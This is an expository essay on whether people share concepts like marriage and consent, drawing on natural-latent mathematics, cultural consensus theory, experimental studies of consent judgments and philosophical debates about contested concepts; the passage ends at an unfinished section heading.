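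Condensation provides a way to score latents but no procedure for finding them. Kirchner tried the score on artificial data with eight positions and seven hidden yes-or-no features: one shared by all eight positions, one by each half, and one by each neighbouring pair. Communities within communities would have the same nested shape. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a neural network's activity into separate features, got 86% of the way to the best possible score. On random windows of twelve tokens (words or parts of words) from web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each token separately. Kirchner thinks this is because nothing in such text lines up with token positions, which Kirchner had chosen as the observables. Kirchner had not yet tested the agreement theorem itself, for instance by training two autoencoders separately and comparing their features.

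### People who belong to both communities

A fifth elder, D, has parents from different valleys and knows all three rules. Adding her hardly changes the condensation. C now has all five tags, a has those of A1, A2 and D, and b has those of B1, B2 and D. The score is still perfect, and D needs no latent of her own because the tags of the two communities' latents can overlap.

D causes more trouble when an observer divides the elders into two groups. If the observer leaves D out, comparing A with B gives the shared core C. If D is placed in B's group, both groups contain a, so the natural latent becomes (C, a). If D is placed in A's group, it becomes (C, b). One person with ties to both communities is enough to make a local custom appear common to both.

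Few people know both sets of rules as well as D does. Suppose she remembers only the rule about land and whether the two communities treat animals alike. Her memory about animals, A's rule about them and B's rule about them are then independent in pairs, but any two determine the third. No perfect condensation exists in this case. If her memory about animals has its own notebook, a visitor who asks about A1, B1 and D together reads four bits when three would be enough. If the clerk instead works out her answer from a and b, a visitor who asks about D alone reads three bits when two would be enough. Demski mentions that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible because of interactions like this, where variables are dependent jointly but not in pairs.

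Eisenstat has a more encouraging example. There are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of one roll of each of two dice, so no die is observed on its own. A person's behaviour might likewise combine the customs of a congregation with those of an employer or a family. For suitable numbers of dice and observations, Eisenstat finds that the biases form a nearly perfect condensation, as long as each die contributes to many observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones. By analogy, an observer could distinguish the customs of two communities even if every member of each also belonged to some other community, but not if the two communities had the same members.

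### Not knowing which community produced the data

So far the observer has known which community each elder comes from. Suppose instead that the observer receives two unsigned reports from the same valley but doesn't know which valley it is. Each report answers the same two questions, one about land and one about animals. The two reports are identical to each other whichever valley they come from, so the two answers together form a natural latent. The latent represents the version of marriage in force in that valley.

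This latent is natural regardless of how likely the observer thinks each valley is. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) studies latents with this property, motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. Suppose an observer mixes several probability distributions over the same observables, giving each some weight, and finds a latent that is approximately natural over the mixture. The theorem is that if the latent stays natural as the weights change, it is also approximately natural over each distribution separately. An observer who finds a robust latent can therefore use it without knowing whose data they are looking at.

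If the latent stays natural for every choice of weights, the proof takes one line, because the observer can put all the weight on one community. The post also gives a version in which the error only has to be insensitive to small changes in the weights. Another pair of communities shows why that condition must hold over a range of weights and not just at one point. The rules about land and animals always match in one community and are always opposite in the other. In an even blend of the two, the rules look independent, so a latent that never varies seems to explain everything. Its error there is zero, the lowest possible value, so a small change in the weights barely affects it. But the same latent leaves 0.03 bits unexplained at a blend of 60 to 40, 0.53 bits at 90 to 10, and a whole bit in either community alone.

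Equal weights can therefore hide a disagreement completely. An observer who can label the sources, even roughly, could check for this by changing their proportions and seeing whether the same latent still qualifies.

The guarantee is also weaker for small communities. The redundancy error over the blend is at least the weighted average of the errors in the separate communities. So a community that supplies half the data has an error at most twice the error over the blend, but one that supplies 1% could have an error a hundred times the error over the blend.

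### When a little evidence changes the concept

The two valleys have rules of the same kind, but the million-bit channel in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is more like a choice between a community where everyone knows a detailed code by heart and one where each household makes its own arrangements. Two reports from the first community would match on all million points, while two from the second would match only by chance. An observer who is nearly certain they are looking at the first community has a natural latent containing the whole code, and one who is nearly certain they are looking at the second has an empty latent. About 50 bits of evidence would turn one observer's predictions into the other's, yet the error in each latent is less than a billionth of a bit.

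An observer who is unsure where some data came from can't take a tiny approximation error as a sign that the concept is safe, because a letterhead or a date might be enough evidence to replace the concept with a completely different one.

One reader of the post doubted that this was a fault. A short paper on a clever experiment can decide between two theories of the brain, and neuroscientists who read it may be right to reorganise everything they thought they knew. By the same reasoning, someone who learns that a set of reports came from the other valley should change their mind about what "marriage" means in them.

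The post's partial repair constructs each latent by *resampling*, which means drawing a fresh value for each observable given the others. The two observers' latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the channel. The observers still disagree about which community they are dealing with, but they now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what they would learn from any particular value of the latent.

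The objection that people keep a separate set of concepts for each rival theory applies here too. An observer who did this would have one model of the community with a code, another of the community without one, and a probability for each, rather than a single latent over the blend. Small changes in probability would then change how much the observer relied on each model, but not the concepts inside them.

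A careful anthropologist might work this way, and the approach suits the two valleys. But the name of the community isn't always part of the natural latent. If every report names its valley, the name can be learned from either report, and the natural latent over two reports from one valley consists of the name and that valley's rules. If the reports are unsigned, even both together may not reveal which valley they came from. The observer can still keep two models, but needs other evidence to choose between them. An AI system trained on text with the sources removed may not have that evidence.

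The objection also leaves open how many models to keep. An observer could keep one for each valley, each village or each household. Condensation would add a latent wherever a group of observables shares information that no larger group shares, but the available groups depend on whom the observer interviewed and about what.

### Versions without a ranking

If we swap the names of the two valleys throughout the example, so that A becomes B and a becomes b, every entropy, score and theorem stays the same. So no calculation based on them could favour A's rule about animals over B's, or show that either is what marriage really requires. C differs only in that both communities follow it, which makes it useful for translation but doesn't make it a good rule.

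In less symmetrical cases, the calculations may appear to favour one community. A perfect condensation, if one exists, is best whatever visitors ask and however often they ask it. Otherwise, as with the elder who remembers only whether the valleys agree, the best arrangement depends on whether visitors ask about her alone more often than about all three elders together. A community can end up with better-organised notebooks because its members ask more questions or supply more of the data, even if it has no better claim to the word.

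Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests a universally correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat aimed to explain what different agents can have in common without assuming that such a way exists. Demski adds that the mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, since condensation also gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to relabelling. In the example, the correct set contains both a and b. The score counts each as one bit, even if a widow in one valley keeps the animals she lives on and a widow in the other loses them.

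## How can one test whether a group of people shares one concept?

The elders in the two valleys knew their own rules perfectly, but real informants forget, guess and misunderstand questions. An anthropologist who hears two different answers therefore can't tell whether the speakers follow different rules or one of them doesn't know the rule. She can't grade their answers either, because the right answers are what she came to learn.

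Romney, Weller and Batchelder showed in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) that a researcher can use the pattern of agreement among people's answers to work out both what the rules are and who knows them. Their method, *cultural consensus theory*, works because people who know the answers agree with each other, while people who are guessing agree only by chance.

### A test with no answer key

The theory makes three assumptions. First, a single set of correct answers, the *answer key*, applies to everyone in the group. Second, once you know the key, one informant's answers don't help you predict another's. This is the mediation condition with the key as the latent. Third, each informant has a fixed *competence*, D, the probability of knowing the answer to any given question. An informant who doesn't know the answer picks one of the L possible answers at random.

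Two informants both know an answer with probability D₁D₂. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability 1/L. So on any question

*probability of a match = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L.*

The anthropologist can observe how often they match and solve for the product of their competences:

*D₁D₂ = (L × match rate − 1)/(L − 1).*

This product is the *corrected match*. For yes-or-no questions, it is twice the match rate minus one.

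Suppose a researcher asks residents of one valley 100 yes-or-no questions about who counts as married there. Nora and Peter give the same answer to 86 of them, Nora and Ruth to 77, and Peter and Ruth to 74. Corrected for guessing, these matches become 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The researcher can now calculate each person's competence without an answer key. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives the square of Nora's competence, 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Peter's is then 0.8 and Ruth's is 0.6.

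With three people there are three equations and three unknowns, so testing the assumptions requires a fourth person. Hugh matches Nora on 68 questions, Peter on 66 and Ruth on 62. Each comparison gives him a competence of 0.4, as expected if everyone's answers reflect the same answer key. The estimates would have differed if, for example, Hugh had copied from Ruth.

But Hugh might instead know another community's rules perfectly, if those rules give the same answers as the valley's on 70 of the 100 questions. His answers alone would look the same as a poorly informed local's. A second outsider from that community would make the difference detectable, because the two would match on all 100 questions, while two locals with a competence of 0.4 should match on only 58.

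With more informants, a computer fits one competence score per person to the whole table of corrected matches. The table's *eigenvalues* measure how much of its pattern each of several independent sets of scores explains. If there is one answer key, the competence scores alone explain everything except noise. Researchers usually require the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second, the average competence to be reasonably high, and no competence to be negative. Somebody with a negative competence would reliably give wrong answers, which suggests that they are following other rules.

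The last step is to infer the answer key, giving more weight to people who know more. Nora is right 95% of the time (she knows 90% of the answers and guesses half the rest correctly), so her "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by 95/5, or 19. The figures for Peter, Ruth and Hugh are 9, 4 and about 2.3. If Nora and Hugh say "yes" while Peter and Ruth say "no", a simple vote is tied, but the weighted odds slightly favour "yes", at about 44 to 36. If the other three all disagree with Nora, their combined answers outweigh hers.

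Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who took a true-or-false quiz of 40 general knowledge questions. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the answer key they inferred was right on 39 questions. The exception was a question about the film *Spartacus*, where most students wrongly believed the star's last name was Burton. Using only four of the students, two of them weak, they still inferred 37 answers correctly. They also calculated that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to answer at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence.

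The *Spartacus* error shows that the method recovers what a group believes, whether or not it is true. That matters less for marriage, because a community can't be wholly mistaken about its own marriage rules.

### When there are two camps

Now suppose the anthropologist interviews two elders from each valley, who each know their own valley's rules perfectly, so elders from the same valley always give the same answers. The result of the test depends on how many of the 100 questions elders from different valleys answer differently.

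| Questions on which the valleys differ | Corrected match between valleys | First eigenvalue ÷ second | Estimated competences | One key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 9 | 0.95 for everyone | Passes |
| 25 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.87 for everyone | Just passes |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | No unique solution | Fails |
| 90 | −0.8 | 9 | Negative for one valley | Fails |

When the valleys differ on half the questions, elders from different valleys agree no more often than people who are guessing, and the test correctly rejects a single answer key. When the valleys differ on only ten questions, the test finds a single answer key, rates the four elders as excellent informants, and treats the ten disputed questions as ties. If the anthropologist had interviewed three elders from A and two from B, the test would have chosen A's answer on all ten.

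Communities that agree about most couples but disagree about a few, such as couples who had only a religious wedding, could easily pass a test of overall agreement. High consensus over a long questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that they agree about the hard cases. Asking more questions about disputed cases makes the test more sensitive to the disagreement, but it also makes the communities look further apart than they are in everyday life.

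The test does detect some real differences. In a Guatemalan town, Weller asked informants which of 27 diseases were contagious and which needed hot or cold remedies. For contagion, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. For remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores. Romney and colleagues looked for a shared answer key among the other 12 informants, found none, and concluded that the town had no coherent beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

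### Looking for several keys

That conclusion was premature. A failed test shows only that there isn't a single key. There could be two or none. Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, developed a way to distinguish these possibilities. Their program randomly assigns people to a given number of groups, works out the most likely key for each group, moves each person to the group whose key fits best, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It does this for different numbers of groups and chooses between the results using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra groups.

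They first tried it on 19 US Senate votes from 2005–2006 that mattered to the union federation AFL-CIO. The two parties voted in nearly opposite ways, as in the last row of the table, and more than half the senators had negative competences. Yet the first eigenvalue was 25 times the second, which on its own would suggest overwhelming consensus. Without using party labels, the program found four groups: 30 Democrats who always took the union side, 15 conservative Republicans, 39 more moderate Republicans, and 14 moderate Democrats together with one independent and one Republican.

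In the Guatemalan data on remedies, Mueller and Veinott found two groups, which agreed on the treatment for 13 diseases and disagreed on the other 14. For those, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold remedies for the rest, while the other did the reverse. The correlations with contagion were 0.79 and −0.85. The opposite signs are unsurprising because Mueller and Veinott had selected the diseases on which the groups disagreed, but the selection didn't guarantee that the answers would correlate with contagion. The informants seem to have agreed that contagion matters to treatment but disagreed about whether it calls for hot or cold remedies.

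*Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) extends consensus theory to allow several keys, with each informant following one of them. In this model, the correlation between two people's answers is the product of three numbers. Two measure how closely each person's answers follow that person's own key, and the third measures how closely the two keys resemble each other. If there is only one key, the third number is always one and the correlations follow the original theory's pattern. If there are several, the number of large eigenvalues suggests how many. Researchers can then check a proposed number of keys by simulating data from the fitted model and comparing its eigenvalues with those of the real data.

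This model can represent two valleys whose rules largely overlap, but it must either assign D, the elder who knows both sets of rules, to one valley or give her a key of her own. Condensation instead lets her share the latents of both valleys.

### Does the method assume what it finds?

Robert Aunger thought consensus theory had a more basic problem than the number of answer keys. In *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (1999), he objected that its proponents define culture as what people share and then look for one true version of it behind the varied things a group's members say. He preferred to call a belief cultural if people learned it from others, however few people hold it.

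The two definitions give different results. People learn hot-cold theories of illness from each other, and the theories go back to Hippocrates, but studies using the consensus method had repeatedly found too little agreement to call them cultural. Boster and Weller then found that Americans, who had no explicit theory of hot and cold foods, agreed as much when sorting foods into hot and cold as members of a group that had one. The Americans seem to have gone by spiciness and serving temperature. So whether people agree doesn't show whether they have a common tradition.

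Aunger also tested how stable the inferred keys are, using food avoidances reported by 450 people in the Ituri Forest in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He got significantly different keys when he varied which people he included, which questions he used and how he coded the answers. Random samples from one ethnic group differed from each other nearly as much as samples from different ethnic groups did. He acknowledged that some of these changes broke the method's unwritten rules, so his results may overstate how unstable the method is in normal use.

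Defenders of the method can reply that the data can contradict its assumption of a single key. Romney and colleagues stated that the model doesn't apply when the test fails, and they published the failure on hot and cold remedies themselves. The models with several keys weaken the objection further. If Mueller and Veinott are right, the Guatemalan informants did have a cultural system, as Aunger's definition would suggest, with two versions that a better consensus model could find.

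The objection about sampling is harder to answer, because a key always depends on which people and questions somebody chose, and better statistics can't determine who should count as a member of the community. The same problem arose with the four elders, where the latent depended on how the observer divided them.

### Different concepts or different beliefs?

When people clearly split into two camps over a case, they may have different concepts or only different beliefs about the facts. Suppose two neighbours disagree about whether a bicycle belongs to Maria. If one thinks she bought it and the other thinks she borrowed it, they may have the same concept of ownership. If they agree that she found it abandoned and has looked after it for a year, but still disagree about whether it is hers, they are probably applying different rules. To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, a researcher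 has to make sure everyone accepts the same facts about the case, then check whether they still disagree.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much the concepts behind ordinary words differ between people. They asked 1,799 American participants to compare animals or politicians, with questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each participant answered 36 such questions twice, and the two answers matched 88% of the time, so the responses were fairly stable. They then grouped participants with similar answers, using a statistical model that is weighted toward fewer groups and allows for inconsistency in each person's answers.

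The first experiment, with about 100 participants per word, found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. Two randomly chosen people had an estimated 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same group for an animal, and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. A second experiment with 1,000 people used yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and produced similar numbers of groups.

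These results show that people have different associations with a word, but they are weaker evidence that people have different concepts. Two birdwatchers could agree about every finch they see and still disagree about whether finches are more like whales or penguins. Participants who disagreed about whether Donald Trump is interesting probably had different opinions of the same man. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have understood "interesting" differently, though they point out that, on several theories of concepts, the features people attach to "Trump" are part of what the word means. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) argues that speakers can coordinate without sharing concepts. If so, much of this variation may have little effect on conversation.

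Participants also estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer they gave. They typically said about two-thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their estimates rose only for questions on which nearly everyone agreed. So asking people whether others share their understanding of a word is a poor way to find out whether others do. Someone in a small minority about what counts as consent may sincerely report that most people agree with them.

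### Whether a lie defeats consent

*Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) fixed the facts much more firmly. In one of its stories, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men. Frank is married, tells her he isn't, and she agrees to sleep with him. Participants all knew that Frank had lied, that he knew the lie mattered, and that Ellen would otherwise have refused. Most legal scholars and philosophers who write about consent think such a lie defeats it, although courts often decide otherwise. On average, participants rated Ellen's consent at 77 on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated Frank's wrongness at 85 out of 100, so they weren't excusing him.

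The table gives average ratings from several of her experiments, all with participants in the United States.

| What happened | Average consent rating |
|---|---|
| Police say they want to search for drugs but are looking for guns | 82 |
| A man lies about being married | 77 |
| A seller lies to house buyers about termites | 73 |
| A surgeon lies about whether insurance will pay for an ankle operation | 67 |
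| A man lies about having HIV and infects his partner | 49 |
| A man threatens to reveal a woman's secret unless she sleeps with him | 31 |
| A man pretends to be his twin brother, the woman's boyfriend | 26 |
| A surgeon performs a bunion operation that the patient has refused | 8 |

Participants apparently took "consent" to mean more than saying yes, since they gave a low rating to the woman who agreed when facing blackmail. They also attached moral weight to agreement based on a lie. Compared with a patient who refused the bunion operation, a patient who accepted it because the surgeon lied about insurance got a higher consent rating (42 instead of 8), and participants thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating.

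Sommers argues that ordinary people distinguish lies about the essence of an act from lies about its circumstances. Most people care a great deal whether a partner is married, but sex with a married man is still the act Ellen agreed to, whereas sex with the wrong twin is a different act. To test whether essence or importance better explains judgments of consent, Sommers wrote stories in which the lie about essence was the less important one. Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to be useful. In one version, the professor lies about whether the students will learn anything, which matters a lot to Brett. In the other, the professor lies about which part of Brett's body the examination will involve, which matters less to him. Sommers concluded that essence was the better explanation. The English Court of Appeal drew a similar line in *Lawrance*, the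 vasectomy case.

"Essence" explains little if it only means whatever people think consent depends on. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) therefore tried two linguistic tests of how people represent actions, neither of which mentions consent. The "by" test predicted judgments of consent, but the "basically doing" test did not. This gives the idea of essence some independent support, though the result depends on which test one uses.

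Ordinary judgments about consent also depend partly on autonomy. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers found that participants were less likely to accept consent as valid when the person lacked the capacity to make an autonomous decision. Participants' ratings did not fall when the person had that capacity but failed to use it.

Because the stories fixed the facts, Sommers's participants and the theorists can't be disagreeing about what happened. They seem to have different rules for what consent requires, which makes their disagreement much better evidence of different conceptions than judgments about finches are.

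It is less clear whether the participants shared a single rule. Ratings of the lie about HIV had a standard deviation of 42, close to the 50 that would result if half the participants had answered 0 and half 100. So the average of 49 doesn't mean that most people were undecided. Mueller and Veinott make the same point with an imaginary group of 18 Catholics and two Lutherans, which is 90% Catholic although no member is 90% Catholic. Some of Sommers's participants may believe that any serious lie defeats consent. Or they may all apply the test of essence but disagree about whether a partner's HIV status is part of the act, in which case they share a rule and disagree about how it applies. Participants' demographic characteristics didn't consistently predict their answers, so if there are camps, they don't correspond neatly to age, sex or income.

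A third possibility is that individuals are torn. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024), in *Self-Deception*, tested for this with another disputed concept. Philosophers disagree about whether self-deception requires an intention to deceive yourself, an earlier true belief, or success in acquiring a false one, and ordinary people's answers partly supported several of these theories. The researchers gave each participant 46 cases and tested whether that person's answers were better explained by a strict definition, which could differ from person to person, or by weighing several features and wavering when a case had only some of them. The second explanation fitted better, which suggests that most of the apparent disagreement between people was conflict within each of them.

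The same approach could show whether people fall into rival camps over consent, but it needs many judgments from each person. In the experiment that compared lies about marriage, HIV and identity, each participant judged only one of the three.

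## Do people who disagree about marriage or consent disagree about one thing?

An English visitor and an American host may argue about whether a room is on the first floor or the second, even though they agree about how many flights of stairs lead up to it. Both are right, and the argument ends once one of them remembers that the English call the floor at street level the ground floor. Sommers's participants and the legal theorists also agree about the facts when they disagree about whether Ellen consented to sleep with Frank. But telling them that they use "consent" in two ways probably wouldn't end their argument, and the same goes for people on opposite sides of a dispute about marriage. Philosophers disagree about why such arguments continue and whether the two sides are talking about the same thing.

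### Gallie's champions

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a sport like skittles to show how people could argue forever about one thing without being confused. Every team bowls, but one trains for speed, another for direction, and others for height, swerve or spin. There are no points or judges. The champions are whoever plays the game best, and play never stops, so they can lose the title any day. At any moment, everyone accepts the team with the largest and loudest following as the effective champion. Supporters of the other teams still call their own side the true champions and try to win over the rest.

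Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life work roughly like this. He gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It credits people with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
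5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and uses the concept both to attack and to defend.
6. Every side's use derives from an original exemplar whose authority they all accept.
7. It is plausible that competition between the sides develops the exemplar's achievement as well as circumstances allow.

Gallie's last two conditions address the worry that a team trying to bowl fast and a team trying to bowl straight may be playing different games. He replied that they are playing the same game if both learned it from the same earlier team, or succession of teams, and both accept that those earlier players showed how it should be played. Since the earlier players bowled both fast and straight, their successors can disagree about which mattered more.

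Gallie also thought that argument has a role in such disputes, even though it can't settle them. A wavering supporter of one team might watch another team's brilliant fast bowling and realise that speed was what he had admired in the original players all along. His friends might feel the force of the display without changing sides. Gallie thought this was enough to make the waverer's conversion rational.

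One of Gallie's examples comes from marriage. Someone says that a man was a good husband, and someone else agrees that he was faithful, sober and hard-working, then adds "but…". Gallie's conditions fit "good husband" much better than "husband", because a registrar who marries a couple isn't praising them. They fit consent badly too, because saying that a patient consented may excuse the surgeon but doesn't normally credit the patient with an achievement.

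People may disagree even about whether a concept involves praise. Van der Burg (2016) argues in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept* that people disagree about law in this way, because some theorists define it by neutral facts and others by an ideal of legality. Marriage could be another example, since some people see it as a neutral legal status and others as a sacrament or lifelong promise that deserves great praise.

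### The trouble with the exemplar

Harris, in *The incoherence of essentially contested concepts*, argues that if everyone accepts the authority of a shared exemplar, they have enough common ground to settle the dispute by consulting it. He concludes that the idea of an essentially contested concept is incoherent. But if the exemplar is too vague to settle anything, it's unclear how it unites the parties. A similar dilemma arises about the concept itself. If the parties agree on its core, they disagree only about its edges, and if they don't, there is no one thing for them to disagree about.

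Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, replies that the parties share a piece of history. The Christian Right and the Christian Left in the United States both claim to be the heirs of a tradition that includes the Bible and the life of Jesus. Evnine compares them to two children arguing over which of them inherits their parents' cow. Inventing a second word for "cow" wouldn't help, because there is only one animal and they both want it. Evidence can still matter, for instance if a historian shows that a teaching one side relies on was a minor part of the early tradition. But Evnine thinks there is no fact about which side is the rightful heir unless something like a legal system exists to decide between them.

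This answers the dilemma, but only for some of the concepts usually called essentially contested. Evnine accepts Christianity and art as examples but rejects freedom, power and social justice. He also rejects religion in general, because separate religions needn't belong to a common tradition. By the same reasoning, two churches could fight over the inheritance of Christian marriage, but two peoples whose customs developed independently couldn't fight over the inheritance of marriage as such.

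Van der Burg would drop the exemplar. He reports the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's suggestion that a common problem, to which people give different answers, may unite a contested concept. Most societies have to decide who is responsible for children and who inherits from the dead, so the suggestion would let unrelated customs count as rival versions of marriage. But it is too broad, because guardianship and wills also deal with those problems and are not forms of marriage.

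### One practice and its best interpretation

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished a *concept*, which people in a dispute share, from their rival *conceptions* of what it requires. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin popularized the distinction. As van der Burg explains, Dworkin thought that one conception is better than the others, so a legal question can have a right answer even when lawyers disagree about it. Gallie, by contrast, saw no general principle for deciding which use of a contested concept is best.

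Dworkin called concepts of this kind *interpretive*. People who share an interpretive concept share a practice, and the best interpretation of that practice determines how the concept correctly applies. A good interpretation has to fit most of what people do and give the practice a point that justifies it.

*What are the debates on same-sex marriage … about?* (2020), a paper in *Inquiry*, recounts an example of such an argument from *Obergefell*, the 2015 case in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage. Michigan's lawyer argued that the state's interest in marriage was to bind children to their biological parents, not to promote love and commitment. Some justices pointed out that this would exclude opposite-sex couples who couldn't have children, although Michigan gave them marriage licences. In Dworkin's terms, the proposed justification didn't fit the practice.

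Two interpretations might each fit well enough, however, and appeal to people with different moral views. One might treat marriage as a public promise of mutual care, and the other as an arrangement for households in which children may grow up. Many critics have rejected Dworkin's claim that such cases have a right answer. His defenders can reply that an interpretation may be best even if nobody can prove it to everyone. Van der Burg observes that opposing lawyers can each sincerely believe their own reading is best while admitting they have no conclusive argument for it.

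That reply allows for a right answer but gives no one a way to check it. Dworkin's account also needs a shared practice, and it isn't obvious where one practice ends and another begins. If the two valleys share a practice, at least one of them has been wrong about the animals, but if their practices are separate, each has its own best interpretation and they needn't disagree at all.

### Disagreeing without a shared meaning

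Gallie, Evnine and Dworkin all look for something the two sides have in common. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that it need not be the meaning of their words. They start from a story by the philosopher R. M. Hare, in which a missionary calls people good for being meek and gentle, while the islanders he visits call people good for being bold and collecting scalps. Hare thought the missionary and the islanders obviously disagree, and inferred that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reject the inference because two people can mean different things by a word and still disagree about how to use it.

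They call such a dispute a *metalinguistic negotiation* if the speakers conduct it by using the word instead of openly discussing how it should be used. People who agree about Pluto's size and orbit can still argue about whether it is a planet, each pushing for a certain use of "planet" by applying the word or refusing to. On this analysis, someone who says that two men can't marry and someone who says they can might both be speaking truly, each in their own sense of "marry". Their disagreement is about which sense the word should have. This matters more than the numbering of floors because a pension, an inheritance and a couple's standing among their neighbours may all depend on the word.

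One objection is that this view makes people seem oddly unaware of what they are doing. As the *Inquiry* paper points out, opponents of same-sex marriage don't always reply, "That isn't what we mean by 'marriage'." If the two sides meant different things by the word, campaigners would be wrong to think they had contradicted their opponents, and their opponents would have missed the difference in meaning. Plunkett and Sundell can answer that the speakers do contradict each other about how to use the word, and that such negotiations are usually tacit, so neither side has to realise it is taking part in one.

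Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. It isn't necessary because two people could use "marriage" in the same way and disagree about whether anyone should marry. It isn't sufficient because two editors could negotiate whether their newspaper will use "wedding" for a ceremony at a register office without disagreeing about how anyone should treat the couple. Plunkett and Sundell make a more limited claim, since they don't insist on their analysis for any particular subject. A later article, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, adds that their argument requires only that metalinguistic negotiation occurs and that the disputes in question are plausible examples of it, whatever the linguistic mechanism. Their limited claim is enough to show that a lively argument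 about marriage is not in itself evidence that both sides have the same concept.

### Could everyone be wrong about marriage?

According to *externalism*, what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed this idea for words like "water". People introduced the word for the liquid in lakes and rivers, and it applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as those samples. Speakers used the word for centuries before anyone knew what that nature was. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and concluded that this liquid isn't water.

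Sally Haslanger extended externalism to social terms. If "marriage" refers to a social kind, then people who define it as the union of a man and a woman may be mistaken about its nature, even if they are the majority. Both sides are then talking about the same thing, and at least one is wrong about it. Campaigners who offer a new definition could be reporting a discovery. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, distinguishes this kind of better understanding from changes to the concept itself.

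Derek Ball, whose account the *Inquiry* paper discusses, thinks a definition people come to accept can partly settle what the word meant before they accepted it. If he is right, the outcome of today's argument would help determine what someone in 1950 was referring to.

Thomasson's argument that a community can't be wholly wrong about its own marriages is a serious obstacle. Chemists could make discoveries about water because it has a nature that its appearance doesn't reveal. If marriage exists only because people accept rules about who is married, it seems to have no hidden nature to discover. The *Inquiry* paper goes further, concluding that those who create an institution must know both what is sufficient and what is necessary for something to belong to it.

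Externalists can reply that people may be mistaken about their own institutions. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that people can hold false theories about money, and that social scientists learn things about institutions that the participants don't know. Millikan's view also allows for mistakes. It holds that actual marriages copied from earlier ones help establish the kind, and people can copy a practice faithfully but describe it badly. The *Inquiry* paper responds to Guala that the accepted rules state the conditions something *ought* to meet to count. If so, a study of how couples live couldn't correct those rules, though it might show that few couples meet them.

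The paper itself proposes that people are arguing about what "marriage" means *as used in law*. Legislators wrote the rules and most other people have never read them, so ordinary speakers can be wrong about what the word means even if marriage has no hidden nature. The proposal explains why campaigners would argue that existing marriage already covers same-sex couples. If they are right, those couples already have the right to marry, and recognising it is a smaller step than creating a new institution. The proposal also explains why people argue about what marriage is for, since knowing what legislators wanted to achieve helps in interpreting what they wrote. Because laws differ, the same argument could be correct in one country but not in another.

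The paper argues that marriage law does more than record an existing social institution, so a dispute about the law need not really be a dispute about that institution. The law of marriage includes more than the marriage statutes. In *Obergefell*, the lawyers also argued about the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which limits what states may do regardless of what their residents think marriage is. Legislators may also deliberately depart from the social understanding of marriage, for example to deny some people its benefits.

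This is a good account of people who disagree about what the current law means. It doesn't cover those who agree that the law excludes same-sex couples and argue about whether to change it, a debate that the paper sets aside. It also doesn't help with the widow whose congregation regards her marriage as valid, because no legislature wrote the congregation's rules.

### Married, but not truly married

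Some disputes may arise because people can apply the same word by two standards. In 2013, Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman described *dual-character concepts*, which have one descriptive criterion and a separate ideal one. Pennanen, in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, explains that we can recognise these concepts because people will say that one thing is an X but not a true X, and that another isn't an X but is a true X.

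Marriage seems to allow both judgments. Someone might say that a couple who share only a surname and a tax return don't have a true marriage, and that an unregistered couple who have cared for each other for forty years do. Pennanen argues that Gallie's contested concepts have the same structure. In Gallie's own example, sports fans concede that another team is the effective champion but insist that their own is the true one. Evnine likewise notes that rival Christians usually argue about which of them represents the *real* Christianity.

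The distinction shows that some disputes are only apparent. If one neighbour means that a couple are registered and the other means that they are devoted, both can be right. But if both mean devotion and still disagree about whether the marriage is a true one, they need a further account of what makes an ideal the right one. Pennanen doesn't claim to explain how rival uses can belong to a single concept.

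### Three accounts of consent

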